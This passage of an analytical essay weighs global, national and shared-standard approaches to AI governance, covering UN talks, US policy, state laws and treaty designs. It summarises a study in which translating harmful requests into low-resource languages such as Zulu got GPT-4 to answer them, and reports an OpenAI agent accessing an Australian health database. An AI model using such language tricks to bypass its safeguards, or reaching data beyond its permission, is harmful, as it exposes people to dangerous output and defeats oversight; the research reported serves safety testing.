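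The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations describes it as a place for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what has worked, with a seat for every country. The chairs' summary recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead talks among governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. If the talks succeed, governments will have a shared list of priorities but no obligation to act on them.

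The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Two of the five, the United States and Russia, want controls on AI to stay national. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* (2026) reported that the September meeting ended without an agreement.

### Every country, or the few that build the models

Supporters of binding rules disagree about who has to join. President Alexander Stubb of Finland would personally prefer a new UN institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. He has left the form open because some governments are wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway has also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway,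 Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But he regards the G7 and the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, as more focused forums for progress. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has raised the idea of a "technology stability" board, according to Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

The main argument for a small agreement is that few countries need to join. The United States and China produce most of the leading models, so a limit on training that both accepted would cover most of the companies able to build a dangerous model, and two governments can usually reach a deal sooner than 193. The two countries have already announced a channel for AI incidents.

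Bengio gave the main argument for including everyone when he told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all". A practical argument is that people can misuse a model anywhere, and a country outside the agreement could host stolen weights or, later, a new developer. Governments that had no part in writing a rule may also make little effort to enforce it.

Neither the United States nor China had signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal or the Paris declaration when they were launched, though the US Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color. France also obtained the signatures of three large American companies, but companies can abandon voluntary promises at any time.

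Limits on training depend far more on whether the United States and China join than on the total number of members. An agreement among all the other countries would leave most leading developers free to train what they liked, although it could restrict where they sell it. Measures against misuse need many more countries. A small agreement that others could join later might serve both purposes if it offered later members benefits such as test results and training for their regulators.

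### Slowness, enforcement and concentrated power

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws instead, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could do that and negotiate at the same time. International law can also be made quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. It was responding to a disaster, though, and supporters of AI limits want governments to act before one.

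A treaty can also allow for later changes. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers if the parties can't reach consensus. The change then binds all parties. An AI treaty could let its parties update compute thresholds and tests the same way.

Enforcement is a harder problem. The TRT World article calls verification "insurmountable" because inspectors could count nuclear warheads, while developers can train AI models in secret and copy them onto ordinary hardware. This is largely right about finished models, but training a leading model is harder to hide because it takes a very large number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Governments could also shut companies that break the rules out of their markets, as Aguirre proposes, but they have no comparable way to punish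 the United States or China. An agreement between those two countries would last only as long as each thought it worthwhile and could see that the other was complying. Even the TRT World article recommends narrow agreements in high-risk areas, including notification of AI incidents that affect critical infrastructure. This recommendation is close to Amodei's approach.

Binding rules could also concentrate power in a body that can forbid companies to train models. Licensing tends to protect companies that already have licences, because newcomers find the paperwork and insurance harder to afford. Bengio counts concentrated power among the three main threats from AI, but he would presumably reply that a small group in a handful of countries already makes these decisions. Altman, who belongs to that group, told the Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful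 models to impose its worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

Careful design could reduce some of this danger. A licensing body could have the power to refuse a model without owning any models, a separate body could hear appeals, and a high threshold would spare small companies. Those precautions would do little about inequality between states. If the United States and China wrote the limits by themselves, every other country would have to rely on their judgement of what is safe, much as most do now.

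## The case for national rules

Two arguments for leaving AI rules to individual countries often appear together, although a government can accept either one alone. The US government argues that nobody should fix worldwide rules for a technology that is still changing this fast, so each country should build its own expertise and share what works. The other argument is that AI helps or harms people in particular hospitals, courts and languages, and people writing one rule for every country can't foresee the details. The US argument covers all AI, including the most powerful models, while the second is mostly about how people use AI.

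### The American position

Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2026 that his government would not accept a "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*). *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (News, 2026) reports that he agreed the technology was advancing quickly but denied that this was a reason to pause it or constrain it with new global structures. He said Americans' elected representatives would make rules for Americans, and he told other governments to "do the same for your people". He would limit international cooperation to sharing good practice.

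The United States held this position before the speech. In a 2025 Security Council debate, it warned that centralised control could stifle innovation and concentrate power, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international efforts had produced burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, a passage quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

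The American position rests mostly on sovereignty and economic growth, but uncertainty about the technology is a stronger argument for it. A rule has to refer to something regulators can measure, and they have already had trouble with outdated compute thresholds and the EU's unfinished technical standards. If one country picks a poor test, others can see the results and pick a different one. But if a treaty has committed every country to the same test, none of them can see how an alternative works in practice, and companies that have paid to comply may well oppose a change.

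If a global rule were too strict, the mistake would be especially hard to detect, because nobody would see the benefits it had prevented. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) used nuclear power as a warning, calling it a source of abundance that the world left unrealised for decades.

Uncertainty is mainly an argument against fixed limits, such as a pass mark or a ban on models above a certain size. It is a poor argument against a common duty to report incidents, since governments that don't understand a technology have a greater need to hear about its failures. The case for waiting also depends on governments using the time to learn.

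The United States can also claim to have learned something. Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and rules out compulsory licensing. It also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order doesn't mention testing and gives the government's standards institute only a consultative role. The institute's AI centre has separate agreements with five developers to evaluate their models. The government's access to the best models therefore depends largely on the companies' consent.

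American officials are willing to agree on common AI policies with other countries, as long as no international body can enforce them. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that the administration saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided how, Nextgov reported. Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the UN, endorsed narrow agreements with China on subjects such as nuclear weapons systems and human oversight of military commands, according to Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry*. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a joint statement in June supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

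### Hospitals, courts and existing regulators

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* bases its argument on how well rules fit local conditions. It predicts that governance will increasingly emerge where organisations use AI, such as in banks making credit decisions, laboratories developing diagnostics, and city governments choosing investments. This claim covers only the adoption of AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres.

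Suppose hospitals in Norway and Nigeria buy the same AI system to decide which patients a doctor should see first. The Norwegian hospital has enough doctors, so a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary appointment. The Nigerian hospital has one doctor on duty, and a false alarm takes that doctor away from someone who may be dying. The two countries could sensibly demand different error rates. A global rule would either set one rate, which would be wrong for at least one hospital, or require the system to be "accurate enough for its purpose", which would leave the decision to national regulators.

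Law varies between countries even more than medicine does. A chatbot that correctly tells a tenant in Berlin how to fight an eviction could give a tenant in Mumbai advice that causes them to lose their case.

Some governments already regulate on this basis. India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 are non-binding principles that rely on existing laws and institutions. They also call for new coordinating bodies, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*. Singapore has no comprehensive AI statute either. It combines voluntary frameworks and testing tools with sector-specific rules. In Geneva in July, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked governments to move from regulating the technology to governing its impact and outcomes, according to WAM's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026).

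A bank regulator has a considerable advantage over a new AI agency because it knows what a bad loan decision looks like. But general-purpose models don't belong to any one sector. If a model has a flaw that affects banks, hospitals and schools, each regulator will see a few odd cases and none may recognise the cause. Singapore seems to accept that the most advanced models need more than sector regulation, since it joined September's appeal for mandatory testing before deployment.

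### How models differ between languages and countries

The best evidence for fitting rules to local conditions comes from giving a model the same task in different languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, four languages with little text available for training, could get a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of them.

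In 2025, Singapore's AI safety institute led a similar test for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced models. Participants from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK helped test two models with openly available weights in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Cantonese. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers and found that its reliability varied, so a country that relied on automatic grading could misjudge how safe a model was in its own language.

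Accuracy also varies. Junho Myung and colleagues built a test called BLEnD (2024) from questions about everyday life, such as food and holidays, in 16 countries and regions. GPT-4's accuracy on short answers differed by as much as 57 percentage points between cultures. For cultures whose languages have little text online, models did better in English than in the local language. Homeland Security News Wire describes cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose patients in poorer countries because their training data came from rich countries and lacked darker skin tones and different patterns of disease.

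GPT-4 was released in 2023, and newer models handle most languages much better, so these figures are a poor guide to how large the gaps are today. They do show that a model can pass a test in English and fail the same test in another language.

That is a strong reason for local testing, but it doesn't mean every country needs its own rule. A common rule could require developers to test a model in every language in which they sell it. Homeland Security News Wire uses the cancer example to argue for shared standards and central coordination. People who speak the language and know the patients are best placed to find the failure, but a rule shared by many countries is more likely than one country's rule to make a large developer fix it. The Zulu result isn't a purely local problem either, because Yong and colleagues needed only free translation software, and an English speaker anywhere could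 have used the same gap.

### Voters, experiments and the risk of capture

Voters can remove the people who write national rules. If a legislature bans a useful medical chatbot, patients will object and the legislature can repeal the ban, while an official of a world regulator would be several steps removed from any electorate. But national lawmakers don't answer to people in other countries. Kenyans who suffer from a weak Californian law can't vote in California, whereas their government would at least have a seat in an international body.

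Separate rules also let countries try different approaches. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, calls the American states "laboratories of democracy" whose results can guide Congress (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Countries could learn from one another in the same way. From 2028, for example, other governments will be able to compare what developers disclose in Illinois, which requires outside audits, with what they disclose in California, which doesn't. This helps only if governments study the results and act on them.

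If a single regulator approved a dangerous model by mistake, every country that relied on it would be exposed. Companies would also have only one set of officials to lobby, and governments would fight over control of the institution. In New Delhi, Kratsios went further, warning that centralised management in the name of safety increases the danger of "tyrannical control". With twenty regulators, a developer would have to win over all of them, and one sceptical regulator could publish evidence that the others had missed. This protection is weaker before a model's release, because only the government where the developer works can easily stop training.

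Poorer countries also have reason to distrust global rules because richer countries would probably write them. In an announcement published by IT-Online, the UN acknowledges that countries with advanced AI industries have mostly shaped AI governance so far, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. A country that keeps the right to make its own rules can reject a standard that suits somebody else. Kratsios also argues that policy focused on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy.

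China draws the opposite conclusion from the same inequality. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. But he also warned that fragmented technical standards could endanger global security, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A small country may also gain little from its right to refuse. If a developer earns little there, it can withdraw rather than comply, and the country then has to choose between its rule and the product.

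### What a country can adapt without its own evaluators

Before July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the rankings don't represent world opinion, but they suggest that many governments see their own lack of capacity as a more immediate problem than safety.

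Tanner and colleagues report that the UN scientific panel found the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. The panel also counts talent and the ability to govern AI as part of the divide between countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the chairs of the Geneva meeting, attended by delegations from 163 countries, likewise wanted to move beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it.

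A government without evaluators can easily copy a rule from elsewhere, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If none of its own companies train models of that size, the rule will apply only to foreign developers, and officials will have to accept whatever documents those developers send. They won't know whether the threshold is still sensible, or whether an EU test missed a danger that matters more in their own country.

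Some adaptation needs little technical capacity. A health ministry can decide that a doctor must confirm every AI diagnosis, and a court can forbid lawyers from filing citations they haven't checked. Testing a model in a local language takes more work, but mostly from people the country already has: native speakers, doctors, teachers and lawyers. Kenya, which took part in the joint language exercise, can judge whether an answer in Kiswahili is dangerous without having a leading AI developer. Finding out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder, and most countries will have to rely on somebody else's results.

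So a country without evaluators can often adapt the rules on using AI, but it can do little more than copy the rules on the most dangerous capabilities. "Build domestic capacity" is sound advice for the long run, but the country remains dependent on others while it does so. The American programmes that Kratsios announced in New Delhi would finance purchases of American AI and send volunteers to help deploy it, but none was for training foreign regulators to test models.

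Countries that depend on American technology also risk losing access to it. In February, Kratsios told his audience that US companies would build AI infrastructure for their countries and said "it's yours", but in June the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models.

### Harm that arrives from abroad

Kratsios told the Council that each country should regulate for its own people. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can protect its databases better, but if every government regulates only at home, Australians' safety also depends on California's rules and on US federal rules, which are largely voluntary.

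Separate rules also spread the risk of error when the harm is local, as with a biased hiring tool. Suppose ten countries each have an independent one-in-ten chance of writing a rule that is too weak. On average, one country will get it wrong. A common rule with the same chance of error would also harm one country on average, but it would have a one-in-ten chance of failing in all ten at once, so most people would prefer separate rules.

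For a harm that spreads, such as an engineered epidemic, one weak rule is enough to endanger everyone. If all ten countries could host a developer of dangerous models, the chance that at least one had a weak rule would be 65%, against 10% for the common rule. With only two such countries, which is closer to the present situation, the chance would be 19%. These numbers are invented, and a negotiated rule might be worse than the average national one. But the American argument against relying on a single design is much weaker for this kind of harm.

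A defender of national rules can answer that the countries concerned should deal with such cases directly. Helberg's openness to work on cyberattacks and Waltz's support for guardrails with China fit that answer. This is reasonable as long as the country where the harm starts is willing to help. The argument that rules should fit local conditions was not meant to cover these cases.

### One set of rules at home

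The US administration opposes common international rules for AI but wants common rules within the United States, where it has tried to override state AI laws. In New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and that the administration wanted to help legislators build a national policy framework.

American companies have practical reasons to want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told a panel in December that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would burden small businesses most. His association's chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)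 notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The cost argument applies at least as well globally, because a company that struggles with fifty sets of rules would also struggle with nearly two hundred.

The two American positions can still be consistent. Voters in every state elect Congress, and courts can strike down its laws, but a world regulator would have neither check. Someone who thinks a nation is the largest group able to govern itself democratically can want one rule for the United States and none for the world. But anyone who thinks governance should be as local as possible, or that it is too early to settle on one design, should also want to leave the states alone.

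Many state politicians would divide responsibility differently. In November the National Governors Association asked Congress to let the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Fiefia wants states to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government to handle catastrophic risks because those cross state lines. Catastrophic risks also cross national borders. The lack of a world electorate is a good reason not to let a global regulator overrule Congress, but it is not a reason to oppose a common test that Congress could choose to adopt.

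## The case for common standards with national implementation

Supporters of the middle position want countries to agree on definitions, tests and the form of the evidence. Each country would still write its own law, deciding what companies must do, what result counts as a pass, and how to punish violations.

Supporters of common standards distinguish questions of fact from national choices. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen has the same answer everywhere, but each country's law and politics determine how much of that risk to accept and whether to fine a company or prosecute its directors. Answering the factual question separately in every country wastes scarce specialists' time. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites analysts who expect more than 200 models to exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. If twenty governments each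 tested all of them, they would run more than 4,000 evaluations, many nearly identical, and countries without evaluators would still have no results of their own.

Rebecca Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits, crash tests or even a definition of a car. In this analogy, supporters of common standards with national implementation would have countries share the definition and the crash tests but set their own speed limits.

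The middle position differs from a weak global rule, which might oblige every government to make developers take "appropriate" safety measures. Such a rule gives all countries the same duty but no way to tell whether anyone has met it. Under the middle position, countries share a test, which can be demanding, but need not share any duty. Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100 by how much they help novices plan a biological attack. If one country bans models that score above 20 and another bans those above 40, a model that scores 30 is illegal in the first country and legal in the second, and both governments know that the difference comes from their limits.

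Critics of common standards expect them to drift towards whatever the least ambitious country will accept. In this example, countries must compromise on the choice of test but not on the pass mark. A government that wants its own companies' models to pass could push for multiple-choice questions on textbook biology instead of practical laboratory tasks. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants discussed the same danger at an April 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of dialogues on AI policy. They wanted countries to stay free to set stricter requirements, and that freedom has to include adding harder tests.

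A more basic weakness of the middle position is that the first country would have no power to stop the model that scored 30 from being released in the second. The shared test would give the first country only a warning and grounds for complaint.

### Agreeing on words

To combine their incident reports, countries need a shared definition of an incident. Participants at the April meeting wanted one that separates near misses from failures. They also wanted agreement on who has to report, as duties spread from model developers to companies that build products on their models.

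Specialists in interoperability disagree about what the term means. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, uses it for any deliberate overlap between rules, including several countries writing the same standard into their laws. One participant in April wanted to keep the word for computer systems and shared data formats, and to call different laws that can coexist "compatible". The participant warned that people may otherwise treat a contested policy choice as a technical necessity.

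Governments can agree on a text but mean different things by it. Chinese and Californian officials could both sign a call for "safety testing", with the Chinese thinking mainly of political content and the Californians of biological weapons. Writing an actual test would quickly expose the difference, because the two sides would have to agree on the questions. The April participants thought that countries differ mostly in language and infrastructure, and much less in their goals. That is plausible for the EU and California, whose lists of hazards overlap heavily, but much less so for China, given its content rules.

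### Technical standards and the people who write them

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI. It covers assigning responsibility, assessing risks, keeping records and reviewing performance. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it, and a government can cite it in a law or a public contract instead of writing its own version.

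Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, that laws should define what is acceptable and standards should specify how a company demonstrates it. Their precedent is ISO 27001, an information security management standard that helped companies comply with the EU's data protection law. They point out that ISO 27001 governs a company's processes, while AI rules must also cover how a product behaves, and a model can behave differently when given a new kind of prompt. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limit, so a company could be certified for excellent management and still release a model that fails the biological-weapons test.

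Standards bodies also tend to give industry a large role, since companies can pay employees to attend years of meetings and most charities can't. Some April participants complained that civil society and small organisations have little access to ISO's work. They also said that organisations outside the EU find it hard to influence the standards for the AI Act, which may become the default worldwide. Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can capture a standard and use it to keep smaller rivals out.

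These complaints matter because technical standards often contain policy. A standard that sets the error rate for a diagnostic tool also decides how many patients may get a wrong answer. Leaving pass marks to legislatures limits the companies' influence, provided legislators can recognise the policy choices in a long technical document. The April participants disagreed about whether standards should include human rights requirements. One thought politics would destroy the consensus that standards depend on, while others replied that the people who write standards can't ignore constitutions and international law.

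### Maps and labels

A country that has its own framework can keep it and publish a table matching it to others. One row might pair a passage on testing in the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with the clause on risk assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 and the passage on identifying risks in the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. A company that has done the work for one framework can then see what else the others require. The April participants hoped such tables would show that complying with one framework largely satisfies the rest.

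There are many documents to match. Faveri and colleagues cite datasets of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 American laws and regulations. *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report that participants discussed at the April meeting, suggests treating a few documents as "anchors" and tracing how others "hook" onto them. Participants warned that naming too many anchors would defeat the purpose. A table shows only that two texts cover the same subject. If one requires a company to "consider" outside testing and the other requires the testing itself, a row that matches them will mislead anyone who doesn't read both.

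Wasi and colleagues would go further and attach a machine-readable file to each AI system, which they compare to a nutrition label. Software could check the file and compare it with others. The file would have to report at least two measures of bias (one overall and one for subgroups), the energy the system uses under standard conditions, and the origins of its training data. Each country could then apply its own limits to the same entries. They model the file's adoption on that of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became a common requirement without a treaty, after the US government demanded it from suppliers.

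The proposed label's three subjects leave out biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which weakens it as a tool for governing advanced AI. Two labels also might not be comparable, because experts have no single correct measure of fairness and developers would choose their own and explain the choice. Illinois has already applied the idea to the most dangerous risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois law requires large developers to make the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments in their transparency reports machine-readable. California and New York have no such requirement. The summaries will be easy to compare only if developers also use the same categories and units.

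Common categories would also help countries recognise each other's evaluations. Governments would need to agree on the test, what makes a laboratory competent, and how to check its work. Singapore has some of this in place domestically. It publishes free testing software, matches companies with outside testers, and has started a programme to accredit the testers. For the most advanced models, though, standardised external audits barely exist, so countries have few foreign results to recognise.

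### Laws that accept compliance with other laws

California's SB 53 contains a clause of this kind, limited to incident reporting and to federal rules. The text that AGORA reproduces sets out the procedure:

1. The state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's.
2. A developer tells the office that it will follow the federal standard instead.
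3. California then treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it has broken California law.
4. If the federal standard stops being equivalent, the office must withdraw the designation.

The federal document can be mere guidance, and it doesn't have to require a report to California. A voluntary federal guideline could therefore become enforceable against a company that chose to rely on it. New York has a similar clause for incident reports but also requires developers to provide copies of what they send to federal agencies, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

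Neither these clauses nor the broader one in Illinois covers foreign rules. A legislature could change that by adding the words "or foreign". California would still judge whether the foreign rule was equivalent, punish breaches itself and withdraw the designation if the rule weakened. Foreign and international standards can already influence Californian law less directly. Large developers must explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions in light of widely accepted international standards.

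Companies can also do some of this alignment themselves. On the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI published a single governance framework written to fit the laws of all three states, Mondaq reported.

### One evaluation in three jurisdictions

Suppose the San Francisco company with $20 billion in revenue has a new model ready in early 2028, when Illinois's audit rules apply. It hires an outside laboratory to test whether the model helps novices plan a biological attack. Half the volunteers use the model and half use only a search engine. Biologists then grade the plans without knowing which group produced them. The company wants to use the results in California, Illinois and the EU.

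| | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the results go | A summary in the public transparency report | A similar summary, in machine-readable form | A fuller report to the AI Office, if the company has signed the Code of Practice |
| Who judges the risk | The company, under its own framework | The company, under its own framework | The company, but the AI Office can intervene |
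| What the company still has to do | Report on risks from internal use | Undergo a yearly audit and keep a disclosure statement on file | Assess other risks, such as harmful manipulation; summarise its training data; adopt a copyright policy |

The company can reuse the experiment, which is the most expensive part and includes the volunteers, the grading, the data and the laboratory's account of its methods. It can also reuse much of the text, because California accepts a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a new model and its tests. New York does too, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

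The company can't reuse the legal conclusion. A result that satisfies the company's own framework may not satisfy the AI Office, which can ask for more information or evaluate the model itself. The experiment also can't replace the Illinois audit, because the auditor must check whether the company did what its framework and the law require. If the model later contributes to a disaster, the company will have to report to each authority by that authority's deadline. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* gives the normal limit in Illinois as 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

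Governments that rely on the same experiment are all exposed to its mistakes. If the laboratory recruited volunteers who gave up too easily, all three governments would underestimate the danger. A second laboratory could repeat the experiment from the published methods, which would cost much less than having each government design its own. All three governments would also need updated results if the company changed the model substantially.

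### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving regulation to national authorities but backing a common minimum standard with trade restrictions. These would put pressure on a country that ignores a dangerous result. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft.

States would create an International AI Organization, which would set minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would write the standards into its own law and enforce them. The organisation would then audit each country, checking its laws and its ability to apply them, and certify it if it passed. Certified countries would refuse to import products that used AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

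In one version of the plan, countries would have to impose these bans to keep their own certificates. Suppose Brazil lost its certificate. Under an ordinary agreement, each of its trading partners would prefer to leave the punishment to the others, so perhaps nobody would punish it. Under this version, a partner that kept buying Brazilian AI would risk losing its own certificate, so countries would need to act together to avoid enforcing the rule.

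The national standards might include licences for large models, for the companies that train them and for big data centres. Trager and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's current one, which governments would adjust over time. National regulators would deal with the companies, so a country with a leading developer wouldn't have to give foreign inspectors direct access to its secrets. A country without evaluators could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies but keep the power to punish them itself. The plan borrows from civil aviation, where American regulators can bar the airlines of countries that don't meet international safety standards.

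This is much closer to binding international rules than a shared test is, since a country that wants to trade freely in AI would have little choice but to meet the minimum standards. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find it harder to control imports of software than of physical goods, and that some states might use the audits to spy on rivals' companies. They also acknowledge that if one very large market left, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse.

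The sanction would also be hardest to use against the leading AI producers, where it mattered most, because few certified countries could do without American models today, though they could easily do without AI from a small country. The plan would therefore work best at preventing new havens for careless developers. Under the plan, a small group of states could start and admit others later.

### The instruments governments already have

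The G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, run a voluntary reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes the answers easier to compare, but a well-written answer can still describe an inadequate test. In April, participants called disclosure the foundation of voluntary frameworks and cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a reminder of how much the frameworks depend on companies continuing to share information.

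The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding treaty that leaves some choices to each state. Its Framework Convention on AI requires the states that join to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. For other companies, each state can apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks through other measures. Signing the treaty doesn't bind a state, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The convention sets common principles but no common test for compliance, so two states could both claim to comply while providing very different levels of protection.

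The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to what the middle position requires. It is the group of government institutes that ran the ten-language tests, since renamed to drop the word "safety". Its founding members include the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The institutes can develop tests together without agreeing on what governments should do about the results, which helps explain how the United States can take part while rejecting global regulation. Finlay wants to link the network to the UN's scientific panel so that more countries have a say in what the institutes measure and how. The network cannot require developers to submit their models.

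### One central body or many

The OECD, the Council of Europe, ISO and the network each do part of the work, and nobody is in charge of them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and other agreements to examine whether a single institution would do better.

Separate bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer by encouraging the use of hydrofluorocarbons while climate negotiators were trying to reduce emissions. Hydrofluorocarbons turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to resolve the conflict. Having many bodies also favours rich countries and large companies, which can afford to send people to every meeting. A central institution would save money and could have more influence, as the World Trade Organization has had over trade.

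A central institution also takes a long time to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later talks covered many more subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the difference. Once it exists, a central body may adapt slowly, and it has to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators made most of the 2015 Paris climate agreement non-binding so that the US president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left.

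Two considerations could favour either arrangement. When there are many bodies, governments can take an issue to the one where they expect to win. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over poorer countries' protests. But campaigners used the same tactic to get a treaty banning landmines after slow progress elsewhere. Separate bodies can also coordinate without a central authority. Sometimes they merge, as older trade agreements did into the WTO, though that took decades.

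Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could improve on fragmentation, but a badly designed one could make things worse by blocking better attempts. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to. Although the middle position doesn't need one institution for all of AI, it needs someone with the authority to keep the official version of each important test up to date. Otherwise two countries could end up using the same name for different tests. A voluntary network can do that job while its members agree. Even then, speed may be a problem. Faveri and colleagues' five-year plan for governments doesn't begin its cross-border integration phase until the end of the third year.

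## When separate national rules cause harm

All three sides accept that one country's AI rules can affect people in another, but they disagree about how large those effects are, and so about how much harm separate rules cause. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the closely related question of which public services a national government should provide and which it should leave to towns and regions.

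### Different needs and spillovers

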